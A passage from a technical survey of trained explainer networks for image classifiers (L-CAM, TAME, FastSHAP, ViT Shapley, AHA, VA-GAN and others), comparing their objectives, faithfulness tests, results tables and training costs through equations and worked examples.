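| Whole image | 33.7 / 33.7 | 33.7 / 33.7 | 29.6 / 29.6 | 29.6 / 29.6 |
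| Grad-CAM | 70.5 / 28.8 | 68.5 / 30.8 | 66.3 / 25.6 | 67.3 / 24.8 |
| Fong and colleagues' search | 63.9 / 35.0 | 61.4 / 34.9 | 57.0 / 29.2 | 56.9 / 29.8 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's loss | 59.6 / 39.9 | 50.8 / 36.5 | 39.2 / 31.2 | 41.4 / 30.8 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 74.6 / 38.0 | 73.6 / 34.2 | 69.9 / 31.6 | 65.3 / 27.4 |

On VOC, the explainer has the highest accuracy and competitive overlap. On COCO, an empty mask is more accurate than the explainer for both classifiers, and for ResNet-50, marking the whole image also gives better overlap. Stalder and colleagues found the explainer for ResNet-50 on COCO the hardest to train. In photographs of people, its masks sometimes highlighted an area along the top that matched nothing in that part of the image.

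The row for Dabkowski and Gal's loss uses the same DeepLabV3 network, because their original explainer could not handle several labels per image. The comparison is therefore mainly between training objectives. However, Stalder and colleagues kept some of the printed loss weights, which probably differ from those in the original code, so the row may understate how well that loss can perform.

Matching an object's outline is weak evidence that a map is faithful to the classifier, but some of the examples are more informative. In a photograph of a train, the explainer also marked the tracks. Methods without a second network marked them too, so the classifier probably used the tracks. In another photograph, the explainer marked a "bottle" where there was none, and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%. An explainer that had only learned the labels should have left that mask empty,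 unless it happened to make the same mistake.

The explainer took 8 seconds to process 210 VOC photographs with VGG-16, while RISE took an hour and a quarter and Fong and colleagues' search took almost six hours. Training the explainer took up to 12 hours. Including that time, it is faster than the search for more than about 420 photographs and faster than RISE for more than about 2,000.

### Learning weights for the classifier's feature maps

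Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, use the classifier itself as the encoder. Their method, L-CAM, takes the K feature maps A₁ to A_K from the last convolutional layer and computes a map for class y:

L^(y) = Σₖ wₖ^(y) · Aₖ + b^(y)

A sigmoid then turns the result into a mask. The formula is almost the same as in class activation mapping, but L-CAM learns new weights by testing masks instead of taking them from the classifier. VGG-16 has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, so the explainer consists of just 513 numbers per class.

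During training, L-CAM enlarges the mask, multiplies the photograph by it and runs the classifier again. The loss combines the cross-entropy for the class that the classifier originally predicted with penalties on the mask's area and roughness. The area penalty raises each mask value to the power of 0.3, so a value of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.25, and low values across the whole image are penalized heavily. The loss has no term for the image with the region masked out, so it rewards regions only for being sufficient for the prediction. A variant that applies the mask to the feature maps instead of the photograph did slightly worse.

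*TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2023) extended the idea to three layers of the classifier, since the last layer may not hold everything the classifier uses. Each layer has its own small branch, which processes every position separately and enlarges the result to the size of the largest feature map. A final step combines the branches' outputs into one map per class. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) adapted the same explainer to vision transformers. The ViT-B/16 transformer represents each of a photograph's 196 patches by a list of 768 numbers called a token. T-TAME arranges these tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treats them like convolutional feature maps. It leaves out the class token, an extra token from which the classifier makes its prediction.

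These methods share a test called average drop. It keeps only the highest-ranked pixels and measures the percentage fall in the predicted class's probability, so lower is better. The table gives average drop on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with half of the pixels kept. Score-CAM is a perturbation method that uses the classifier's feature maps as masks.

| Method | Forward passes per map | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
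|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 58.7 | 29.3 | 40.7 |
| Score-CAM | 512 to 2,048 | 45.6 | 26.8 | 44.2 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 42.4 | 36.3 | 31.9 |
| L-CAM | 1 | 37.4 | 29.1 | – |
| T-TAME | 1 | 36.5 | 27.9 | 23.6 |

The trained explainers do well on VGG-16 and the vision transformer, but on ResNet-50 they do about as well as Grad-CAM. With only 15% of pixels kept, T-TAME's average drop in confidence was between 73% and 79% for all three classifiers, so its highest-ranked pixels alone were rarely enough to maintain the classifier's confidence.

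Adding layers reduced the average drop only slightly on ResNet-50, from 29.9 with one layer to 27.9 with three, and two layers did as well as three. Coarser maps can score better. L-CAM's result of 37.4 for VGG-16 comes from 7 by 7 maps, while 14 by 14 maps scored a worse 45.6. Gkartzonika and colleagues suggest that a smaller space makes the right combination of feature maps easier to learn.

The replacement image has a much larger effect. For convolutional networks, T-TAME masks the photograph before normalising its colours, so removed pixels become black. For the transformer, it masks after normalising, so they become average grey. When Ntrougkas and colleagues applied the transformer's procedure to ResNet-50, its average drop rose from 27.9 to 73.6. Applying the convolutional procedure to the transformer raised its average drop only from 23.6 to 25.5. When training such an explainer for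 a convolutional network, it is therefore worth testing several replacement images before tuning anything else.

After training, L-CAM, TAME and T-TAME replace the sigmoid with a rescaling that sets the lowest value in each map to 0 and the highest to 1. A map with almost no variation then looks as strong as any other. In one example, the transformer recognised a spoonbill with high confidence, and T-TAME still produced a map for the second-ranked class, "banana", which had a probability near zero. Stalder and colleagues' explainer keeps the sigmoid, so its maps can show that a class has no support.

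### Predicting where to add noise

All of these explainers alter the photograph during training, apart from the L-CAM variant that masks feature maps. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, also leave the photograph intact and add noise inside the classifier. If R is an activation at a chosen layer, they replace it with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where the noise ε has the same mean μ and standard deviation σ as R has across images. At λ = 1 the activation passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise remains. Training minimises the classifier's cross-entropy plus β times the information that passes through, so the best solution adds noise wherever the classifier can do without the signal.

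With z = (R − μ)/σ, the information cost of one activation is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²z² − 1]

For an activation two standard deviations above its mean, this quantity is 0 at λ = 0, about 1.2 bits at λ = 0.5 and 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9. Summing it over all channels at each position gives a saliency map in bits. These values are upper bounds on the information that passes through. If a region scores zero and the classifier still gets the class right, the classifier didn't need that region, although it may use the region when there is no noise.

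Schulz and colleagues find λ in two ways. The per-image version runs ten optimisation steps, each on ten noisy copies of the photograph, which takes 100 runs of the classifier. The readout version trains a small network on the ImageNet training set to predict λ from feature maps at several depths. After training, it needs one pass per new photograph. That pass doesn't test whether the classifier still works with the noise added, so a second pass with the noise is needed before relying on the zero-scored regions.

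The readout version loses much of the per-image version's quality. One test measures the gap in the classifier's score between removing the least important tiles first and removing the most important tiles first (larger is better). On ResNet-50 with 8 by 8 pixel tiles, the per-image version scored 0.572, while the readout version and Grad-CAM both scored 0.536. In a localisation test, 62% of the per-image version's top pixels fell inside the object's box, compared with 48% for the readout version. Schulz and colleagues recommend the per-image version. Since Grad-CAM is as fast as the readout version and needs no training, the main reason to train the readout network is to get scores in bits.

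### Whether the features must be the classifier's own

An explainer that reads the classifier's feature maps can mark only what those maps respond to. L-CAM could not outline a polar bear if nothing in the last layer responded to bears. But these maps usually respond to much more than the classifier uses for any one class. A classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow may still have feature maps for fur, because it uses them for other animals. L-CAM can give those fur maps a high weight, and only the training loss discourages this.

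Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, tested how much the source of the features matters. P-TAME uses T-TAME's attention module but feeds it features from a separate, frozen network, usually a small ResNet-18. During training, the classifier only scores the masked images. The table shows results for explaining ResNet-50. The removal score is the classifier's average accuracy as the most important pixels are removed, so lower is better, as it is in the other two columns of results.

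| Source of the features | Map size | Average drop, 50% kept | Average drop, 15% kept | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 itself (T-TAME) | 28 × 28 | 27.9 | 78.6 | 24.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 56 × 56 | 29.0 | 77.5 | 26.1 |
| MobileNetV3 | 7 × 7 | 36.6 | 79.8 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-18 trained on only ten classes | 56 × 56 | 36.6 | 84.3 | 28.3 |

Features from ResNet-18 work about as well as the classifier's own, with less than half the computation. The classifier's own features have a better removal score, but so do MobileNetV3's, and Ntrougkas and colleagues point out that fewer cells are easier to rank. The last row uses the same classifier and design as the second row, but its maps are clearly worse because the separate network has learned less. The quality of a map therefore depends partly on knowledge that doesn't come from the classifier.

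P-TAME also passed a sanity check in which Ntrougkas and colleagues randomised ResNet-50's weights and the maps changed sharply. But the trained explainer receives only the predicted class from the classifier, so unless they retrained it after each randomisation, the maps can have changed only because the randomised classifier predicted other classes. The check has a different problem for T-TAME, because randomising the classifier scrambles the explainer's input and would change the maps whatever they described.

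The main drawback of using internal features is lower resolution. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell of a 7 by 7 map covers 32 by 32 pixels, and each cell of T-TAME's transformer maps covers 16 by 16. P-TAME reduces this to 4 by 4. On the transformer, its average drop with half of the pixels kept was better than T-TAME's (19.6 against 23.6), but its removal score was worse (33.9 against 24.7). Schinagl and colleagues' explainer, which also uses a separate network, gives a value for every pixel and follows object boundaries closely. The separate network probably contributes a lot to how closely it follows them. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) instead uses a transformer that outputs importance scores for its own patches in a single pass.

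Vision transformers raise another problem, because a token doesn't have to describe the patch it came from. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) applied classifiers' final layers to individual patch tokens and checked whether tokens on the object scored higher for its class than tokens on the background. Object tokens scored higher in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16, but in only 6.4% for a ViT-B/16 trained with a different optimisation method and 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, another transformer. All the models were accurate. A token's position is therefore weak evidence of where the classifier found its information. This doesn't invalidate T-TAME, because a trained explainer could learn to reverse such a pattern.

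Schaffer and colleagues also note that most of these classifiers predict from the class token alone, so the patch tokens leaving the last block have no effect on the prediction. T-TAME uses these tokens, along with those from the two blocks before. A version that used only the last block had an average drop of 25.0, against 23.6 with all three, so masks made from tokens with no effect on the prediction scored almost as well. If a map should reflect the classifier's own computation, it is safer to use the patch tokens from the second-to-last block, which still feed into the class token.

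## Training a network to predict importance scores

Some explainers output a mask, which is evaluated as a whole during training by how the classifier responds to the masked image. Others output a graded score for each region, estimating how much it contributes to the classifier's output. Researchers can check such a score more directly by removing the region, running the classifier again and measuring how much the output changes. The methods that predict scores differ mainly in which effect the scores estimate and which network is used for the measurements.

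### Learning from measured effects

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, use the simplest effect. They divide each training image into regions, remove one region at a time and measure how much the classifier's loss rises. If ℒ is the loss, y the true label and x∖i the image without region i, the rise and its share of the total are

Δᵢ = ℒ(y, f(x∖i)) − ℒ(y, f(x))

ωᵢ = Δᵢ / Σⱼ Δⱼ

A U-Net learns to predict the shares ωᵢ from the image alone. Its training loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the targets ωᵢ.

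Suppose an image has only two patches. The classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9 when given both patches, 0.6 when given only the first, 0.3 when given only the second and 0.1 when given neither. With the usual loss, −ln p, the intact image has a loss of 0.11. Removing the first patch raises the loss to 1.20, and removing the second raises it to 0.51. The increases are 1.10 and 0.41, and dividing each by their sum gives targets of 0.73 and 0.27.

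CXPlain needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works when gradients are unavailable. Schwab and Karlen used it to explain a random forest that classified short text messages. Preparing the targets takes the most computation. For a 14 by 14 grid, the classifier has to run 197 times per training image, or about two million times for 10,000 images.

The targets also depend on the true label, which the trained explainer doesn't receive. Schwab and Karlen point out that anyone who has the label can calculate the shares directly and doesn't need the explainer. Without the label, the explainer has to infer what the image shows. Using the true label also causes a problem when the classifier is wrong, because removing a misleading region then lowers the loss, so Δᵢ is negative and the formula no longer gives proper shares. CXPlain's scores therefore describe what helps the classifier to be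 right, which makes them less suitable for investigating its mistakes.

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on a classifier that distinguished gorillas from zebras with 97% accuracy. Removing the 30% of pixels that CXPlain ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than removing those chosen by LIME, the best of the other methods. In one photograph, CXPlain marked almost only the gorilla, while LIME also marked the wall behind it. Schwab and Karlen count this in CXPlain's favour, although the classifier may rely on the background, as with the polar bear and the snow. Removing the wall and measuring the loss would have shown which map was right.

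CXPlain can also estimate the uncertainty of its scores. Schwab and Karlen train several explainers, each on a random resample of the training set, then take the median of their scores as the result and the spread as the uncertainty. On handwritten digits, the spread correlated with the actual ranking errors even with five explainers, and more strongly with 100. A narrow spread doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, because all the explainers may have learned the same wrong pattern.

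### Shapley values

Removing one region at a time fails when regions are interchangeable. If either patch alone is enough for a probability of 0.9, removing just one changes nothing, and both rises are zero. Shapley values avoid this by considering every combination of patches. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's profit among its players. Here the players are patches, and the profit v(S) is the class probability when only the patches in the set S are visible. With d patches, the Shapley value of patch i is

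φᵢ = (1/d) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S. This equals the patch's average contribution over all orders in which the patches could appear. The two-patch image has only two orders.

| Order | First patch adds | Second patch adds |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
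| Second, then first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between the probability with both patches (0.9) and with neither (0.1). If either patch alone gives 0.9, each has a Shapley value of 0.40, so both patches now get credit. Shapley values are also in units of probability and, unlike a mask from 0 to 1, can be negative, which shows that a patch counts against a class.

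The 196 patches of a typical vision transformer can be combined into about 10⁵⁹ sets, which is too many to evaluate. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, samples some of these sets for each image. But Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that it needs more than 100,000 runs of a vision transformer per image to converge.

### Learning Shapley values without computing them

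CXPlain's approach would need a training set of finished Shapley values, which would be far too expensive. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, avoid this by using a different definition of the same values. Of all the scores that add up to v(all) − v(none), the Shapley values are those that minimise

E[(v(S) − v(none) − Σ φᵢ)²]

where the sum runs over the visible patches and S is a random set, most often very small or very large. In other words, the scores of the visible patches should add up to the rise in probability that those patches cause together.

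In the two-patch example, S is either the first patch, which raises the probability by 0.5, or the second, which raises it by 0.2. Scores of 0.5 and 0.2 would fit perfectly, but they add up to 0.7 instead of the required 0.8. Adding 0.05 to each score corrects the total with the least error and gives 0.55 and 0.25, the same values as before.

Each training step needs only an image, a random set of patches and the class probabilities for that set. The explainer is trained to minimise the squared difference between the sum of its predicted scores for the patches in the set and the actual rise in class probability. A single set gives little information about any one patch, but the explainer sees many sets and many similar images, which averages out much of the noise. Jethani and colleagues reduce the noise further by pairing each set with its complement and calculating the loss for all classes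 at once.

FastSHAP can make the scores add up correctly by dividing any shortfall equally among the patches, which provably never moves the scores further from the true Shapley values. The image experiments omit this step. Without it, the best scores in the two-patch example would be 0.5 and 0.2, so FastSHAP's image maps are not strictly estimates of Shapley values.

*FastSHAP: Real-Time Shapley Value Estimation* compares FastSHAP with KernelSHAP on tables of data with 12 to 96 columns, where accurate Shapley values could be calculated. KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs to match a single pass of FastSHAP. Accurate Shapley values could not be calculated for images, so the paper measures how often a classifier still chose the original class as the highest-scoring regions were removed (exclusion, lower is better) or added (inclusion, higher is better). The classifier and the explainer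 were both ResNet-50 networks, and the images came from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, exclusion | CIFAR-10, inclusion | Imagenette, exclusion | Imagenette, inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP with the same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

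CXPlain used the same network as FastSHAP, so FastSHAP's better results are fairly good evidence that Shapley values are a better training target than the effect of removing one region. The comparison with KernelSHAP is harder to interpret because both methods estimate the same quantity, yet FastSHAP does better on exclusion and worse on inclusion. KernelSHAP's maps are noisy, while FastSHAP's are smooth and centred on objects. Part of that smoothness may come from the explainer's pretraining on ImageNet rather than from the classifier.

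*Stochastic Amortization* (2024) takes a middle way between CXPlain, which calculates its targets, and FastSHAP, which has none. It trains explainers on quick, inaccurate estimates and finds that this saves a lot of computation and improves accuracy over existing approximations. This can work because a network trained with squared error learns the average of its targets, so random errors tend to cancel out, though systematic errors remain. The approach may also fail if the estimates are too noisy, and it is hard to know in advance how much computation to use on them.

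### What the surrogate measures

Shapley values require the class probability for images with most patches missing, which ordinary classifiers have never seen. Covert and colleagues found that vision transformers cope well when less than a quarter of the patches are missing, but that their outputs become increasingly unreliable beyond that. Both FastSHAP and Covert and colleagues' method therefore use a surrogate. This is usually a copy of the classifier, f, that training adjusts until its output for a masked image is as close as possible to the classifier's output for the whole image. With x_S for the visible patches, the best possible surrogate outputs

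g(x_S) = E[f(x) | x_S]

which is the classifier's average output over all images that contain those patches.

The surrogate learns from the classifier's outputs because training it on labels would make it a separate classifier. Suppose a classifier that relies on snow sees a polar bear on bare rock and gives "polar bear" a probability of 0.02. A surrogate trained on the classifier's outputs should also give 0.02 when every patch is visible. One trained on labels could give 0.95, and maps based on it could not explain the classifier's mistake. The two kinds of surrogate have the same optimum only if the classifier's probabilities match the true label probabilities.

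But even a perfect surrogate doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a few patches alone. Suppose the classifier gives 0.90 to bears on snow and 0.02 to bears without snow, and 95% of bear photographs contain snow. If only the bear is visible, the surrogate's best estimate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.86, because the hidden patches probably contain snow. If snow alone gives 0.90 and an empty image 0.02, the Shapley values are 0.46 for the snow and 0.42 for the bear. The map gives them almost equal credit, although the bear has no effect on the classifier's output.

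Jethani and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the scores reflect the information in each feature and not only the features the model uses in its calculation. But it is a serious drawback for finding out whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. FastSHAP doesn't require a surrogate. On a table of bank marketing data, it was about as accurate without one, when they filled the missing columns with fixed values or with values from other customers. For images, this would mean using the frozen classifier with a replacement image, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs. That is probably still the better choice when looking for shortcuts, as long as the result holds for several different replacement images.

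### Shapley values for vision transformers

Covert and colleagues' method, ViT Shapley, applies FastSHAP's objective to vision transformers. These networks can leave out patches without a replacement image by blocking attention to them in every layer, so the remaining patches receive no information from them. Blocking attention mattered less than the additional training of the surrogate on masked images, after which replacing the missing patches with zeros worked about as well.

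The explainer starts as a copy of the surrogate, with some extra layers that output one score per patch and class. Unlike FastSHAP's image version, it always makes the scores add up to the correct total. Covert and colleagues prove that its average distance from the true Shapley values is at most

√(2 · H · (L − L*))

where L is the explainer's loss, L* is the loss that the exact Shapley values would have, and H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1). For two patches, H is 1. If the explainer outputs 0.50 and 0.30 instead of 0.55 and 0.25, its loss is 0.0050 and L* is 0.0025, so the limit is 0.071, which is also the actual distance. For 196 patches, H is about 5.9. A loss only 0.01 above the optimum then allows a distance of 0.34, which is large for scores that add up to less than 1. L* is also unknown in practice. Covert and colleagues therefore don't recommend the formula for measuring accuracy, but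 it does justify choosing between explainers by their loss on new images.

ViT Shapley had better deletion and insertion scores than ten other methods on Imagenette and on MURA, a collection of X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. For the true class, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.691 on Imagenette and 0.307 on MURA, against 0.779 and 0.537 for the best of the other methods. Its lead was smaller on insertion. KernelSHAP would need an estimated 120,000 runs per image to be as accurate.

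ViT Shapley's advantage over other methods was largest for classes other than the true one. Covert and colleagues removed random sets of patches and compared the fall in class probability with the sum of those patches' scores. The correlation was 0.67 for ViT Shapley and about −0.68 for most other methods, including RISE and Grad-CAM. The other methods tend to produce similar maps for every class, so they often mark evidence against a class as evidence for it. This is a strong reason to use ViT Shapley to find out why a classifier did not choose a class.

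A weakness of these tests is that the surrogate used to train the explainer also scored its maps. ViT Shapley still did best when a separately trained network scored the maps. But when Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images without the marked patches, several other methods were better at removing evidence. They attribute this to the position of the missing patches, which can itself reveal the class. Without position information, ViT Shapley again did best when only a few patches were missing.

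### Optimising deletion and insertion directly

Amortized Hybrid Attribution (AHA) is the explainer by Schinagl and colleagues that earlier sections compared with per-image searches. It is trained to optimise deletion and insertion directly, using a smooth approximation in place of sorting. It doesn't estimate the effect of any one region.

The approximation works on the average scores of grid cells, with 7 to 28 cells per side. With K cells, AHA sets up K target positions, evenly spaced from 1 for the first rank down to 1/K for the last. It then compares the score aᵢ of every cell with every position pⱼ:

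Lᵢⱼ = −(aᵢ − pⱼ)²

AHA adds random noise to these values to vary the order, divides them by a temperature τ, and takes their exponentials. It then uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns of the resulting table in turn, 30 times, so that each adds up to about 1. Each entry is the share of a rank that a cell holds, and a cell's value in the mask for step k is its total share of the first k ranks.

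With only two cells and no noise, the higher-scoring cell's share of the first rank is σ(D/(2τ)), where D is the difference between the scores and σ is the sigmoid function. At τ = 1, the value Schinagl and colleagues use, a difference of 6 gives a share of 95%, so the first deletion step removes nearly all of one cell and very little of the other. A difference of 1 gives 62%, so the step removes a large part of both. Small changes in the scores lead to small changes in the mask, which provides the gradient that ordinary sorting lacks.

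This also helps explain why AHA's maps are not vague, even though deletion and insertion depend only on the order of the scores. If the scores are close together, each step removes a little of every region and the probability falls slowly, so training pushes the scores apart. The size of the gaps has no fixed meaning, however. A region that scores 0.8 is not necessarily twice as important as one that scores 0.4, as it would be if the scores were Shapley values.

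Following the full curves for a 28 by 28 grid would take 784 steps each, so AHA samples only 16. Sampling more barely improved the results, and sampling only eight steps reduced training from 4.5 hours to about two with a small loss of quality. Varying the grid size has a moderate effect. On correctly classified images, the insertion score minus the deletion score was 0.715 with varying grids, 0.710 with a fixed 28 by 28 grid and 0.671 with a fixed 7 by 7 grid.

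### Results and test-time refinement

The following results are for the class that ViT-B/16 predicts for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacement images. ViT-CX and TIS are perturbation methods designed for vision transformers, and LeGrad is a propagation method that uses gradients of the attention scores.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per map |
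|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.167 | 0.567 | 0.006 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 0.014 |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA with refinement | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |
| ViT-CX | 0.175 | 0.571 | 0.860 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |

In a single pass, AHA is slightly better than TIS on deletion but clearly worse on insertion, so TIS is the better method overall if time doesn't matter. With three steps of refinement, the per-image adjustment of the explainer used in the sunglasses experiment, AHA beats TIS on both scores in about half the time. Further steps help only slightly.

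Refinement optimises the same scores that the table reports, on the same images, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. Tests that AHA was not trained on are more informative. ROAD fills removed areas with noisy values estimated from their surroundings, which makes the shape of the hole harder to recognise. On this test, AHA scored 0.555 without refinement, compared with 0.543 for TIS and 0.498 for MDA, so its good results are not just a product of its training objective. On a test that also takes the size of the importance scores into account, MDA scored 0.497 and AHA 0.471.

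These results depend on the classifier, however. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.174 against 0.275) but a worse insertion score (0.591 against 0.627). Refinement raised AHA's insertion score only to 0.608. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for explanation quality.

Another of their experiments helps show how much the maps depend on the particular classifier. They used an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, which works with larger patches, to explain ViT-B/16. On correctly classified images, its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.650, 9% below the 0.715 of the explainer trained for ViT-B/16. In the other direction, the score fell by 5.5%. MDA's scores fell by 24% and 14% in the same two transfers. Schinagl and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers rely on similar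 parts of an object. But MDA has no second network, and its maps transferred less well, so AHA's maps may transfer well partly because of what the explainer and its pretrained backbone have learned about objects. MDA may also fit each classifier too closely, which would exaggerate the difference between the two methods.

Refinement also uses the classifier again after training, so anyone using AHA to look for unexpected behaviour should probably include it, even though it takes over 30 times as long. With an explainer trained for ViT-B/32, three refinement steps raised the result on ViT-B/16 from 0.650 to 0.739.

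### When training pays for itself

The break-even points given earlier for AHA come from a simple formula. If training takes T seconds, a map takes t₁ seconds with the slower method and t₂ seconds with the explainer, the break-even point is

n = T / (t₁ − t₂)

AHA makes up for an hour of training time after 3,600 / (13.645 − 0.016) ≈ 264 maps compared with MDA and about 3,130 compared with TIS. With refinement, the figures are about 275 and 5,800. AHA never makes up the time compared with LeGrad, which is faster than the explainer and needs no training.

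These figures are based on running time and don't account for the number of processors used. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA on four graphics processors but timed the maps on one. If the four processors could run MDA or TIS in parallel, each at the same speed, the break-even points would be four times as high. For the full 4.5 hours of training, that is about 4,800 maps for MDA and 56,000 for TIS.

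By the same calculation, FastSHAP becomes faster than KernelSHAP after about 135 Imagenette images, because training took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP took more than a minute per image. If both use a surrogate, the figure is about 125. FastSHAP would need over 500,000 images to become faster than Grad-CAM. ViT Shapley's explainer takes longer to train, at about 19 hours for Imagenette and 60 hours for the X-rays on two graphics processors.

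### Transferring the ability to explain

In *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, Yoshikawa and colleagues try to avoid training a new explainer for every classifier by changing the classifier's own weights so that it can also explain its predictions. They use task arithmetic, which treats the change in a network's weights during training as a vector that can be added to the weights of another network with the same structure.

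They start with CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and train two versions of it on ImageNet. One learns only to classify. The other also learns to output importance scores for each patch, from example maps supplied by people or by a method such as SHAP or Grad-CAM. The difference between their weights is the "explainability vector". Adding it to a CLIP classifier trained on other images gives

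new weights = classifier's weights + λ · (weights with explanation − weights without)

where λ sets the strength of the change. This assumes that learning to explain changes the weights in roughly the same way for every set of images.

This only works if the weights match, even if the classes do not. Yoshikawa and colleagues make the weights match by building the final layer from CLIP's text representations of the class names and keeping it fixed. They use this layer to score both the whole image and each patch.

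A single vector from ImageNet improved the explanations on ten other datasets and largely preserved accuracy. Random vectors of the same length didn't have this effect. Yoshikawa and colleagues could also partly predict how well the transfer would work on a new dataset, with a correlation of over 0.7 on several measures of quality. Reusing the vector could save a great deal of training for someone with many CLIP classifiers and no example maps.

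But the result is a different classifier. Their tests indicate that its maps are faithful to its own predictions, but the maps may not be faithful to the original's, because two classifiers with similar accuracy can use different evidence. The example maps are also a source of bias. If people drew them around objects, the vector may well cause the classifier to mark objects regardless of what it relies on. The method therefore suits a classifier still in development better than one whose past decisions need explaining.

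## Generators and autoencoders that redraw the image

Some explainers redraw the image to remove or alter the evidence for a class, and the saliency map is the difference between the original and the redrawn image. Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, explain why this suits medical images. Deleting the diseased part of a brain scan leaves a scan with no clear diagnosis, and a mask of the deleted part shows where the disease is but not whether a structure has grown or shrunk. A redrawn scan can show the structure at its healthy size.

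Some of these networks learn only from images and their labels, so their maps show how the classes differ in the data. Others also use the outputs or gradients of a particular classifier, and only their maps can be read as explanations of that classifier. Many of the networks in both groups are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, called the discriminator or critic, cannot distinguish from real ones.

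### A difference map on a small grid

Suppose a chest X-ray has only nine pixels, with brightness from 0 to 100. A patch of pneumonia on the right has a brightness of 80, and a thin rib at the top has 50. The classifier relies only on the patch. A generator redraws the X-ray so that the classifier classifies it as healthy, dimming the patch to 35. The redrawing also blurs the rib, because generators often lose fine detail.

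| Row | Original | Redrawn as healthy | Plain difference | Redrawn, class kept | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20, 50, 20 | 22, 30, 20 | 2, 20, 0 | 22, 32, 20 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Middle | 20, 30, 80 | 20, 30, 35 | 0, 0, 45 | 20, 30, 77 | 0, 0, 42 |
| Bottom | 20, 30, 20 | 20, 28, 20 | 0, 2, 0 | 20, 28, 20 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the difference between the original X-ray and the redrawn one, the rib has a value of 20, almost half that of the pneumonia, although the classifier ignores the rib. This false saliency is a reconstruction error. One remedy is to redraw the original a second time without changing its class and compare the two redrawn images. The rib is missing from both, so it almost disappears from their difference.

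The paired difference can also hide real evidence. If the classifier did rely on the thin structure at the top, both redrawn images would lack it and the map would still show almost nothing there. A useful check is to run the classifier on the redrawn image that should have kept its class. If the probability has changed much, the generator has lost something that the classifier uses.

### Generators trained on labels alone

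Baumgartner and colleagues' method, VA-GAN, turns brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease into scans typical of mild cognitive impairment, a less severe decline that sometimes precedes it. The generator M takes a scan x and outputs a map M(x), which they add to the scan:

y = x + M(x)

The critic D gives every scan a score. Training pushes it to score real scans of mild impairment above the altered ones, while M learns to close the gap. With x₀ for scans of mild impairment and x₁ for scans of Alzheimer's disease, the objective is

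min over M, max over D: E[D(x₀)] − E[D(x₁ + M(x₁))] + λ · E[‖M(x₁)‖₁]

Baumgartner and colleagues limit how abruptly the critic's score can change. The gap between its scores for the two collections of images then approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one collection would have to move to match the other. This works only if the critic stays close to optimal, so they normally update it five times for each update of M. The last term, with λ = 100, penalises the total change to the image, because the generator could otherwise produce an image of a different person's brain.

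Since M outputs only the change, it can leave a region intact by outputting zero there. In the small grid, the rib would stay in the image without M having to redraw it. Reconstruction errors should therefore affect VA-GAN less than methods that redraw the whole image.

To test VA-GAN, Baumgartner and colleagues made 10,000 synthetic images, half of them "patients". Every patient image had a square in the centre and another in one of two corners. They compared the maps with the true squares using normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and ignores the maps' overall strength. VA-GAN scored 0.94, class activation mapping 0.48 and Integrated Gradients, a propagation method, 0.36. The propagation methods mainly marked the central square, which was enough to identify every patient.

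Baumgartner and colleagues see this as a limitation of classifier-based methods, because a doctor wants to know about every sign of a disease. But a map meant to explain a classifier should show only what the classifier uses. If the classifier uses only the central square, the map should leave out the corner square. VA-GAN would mark both squares, because it never uses the classifier.

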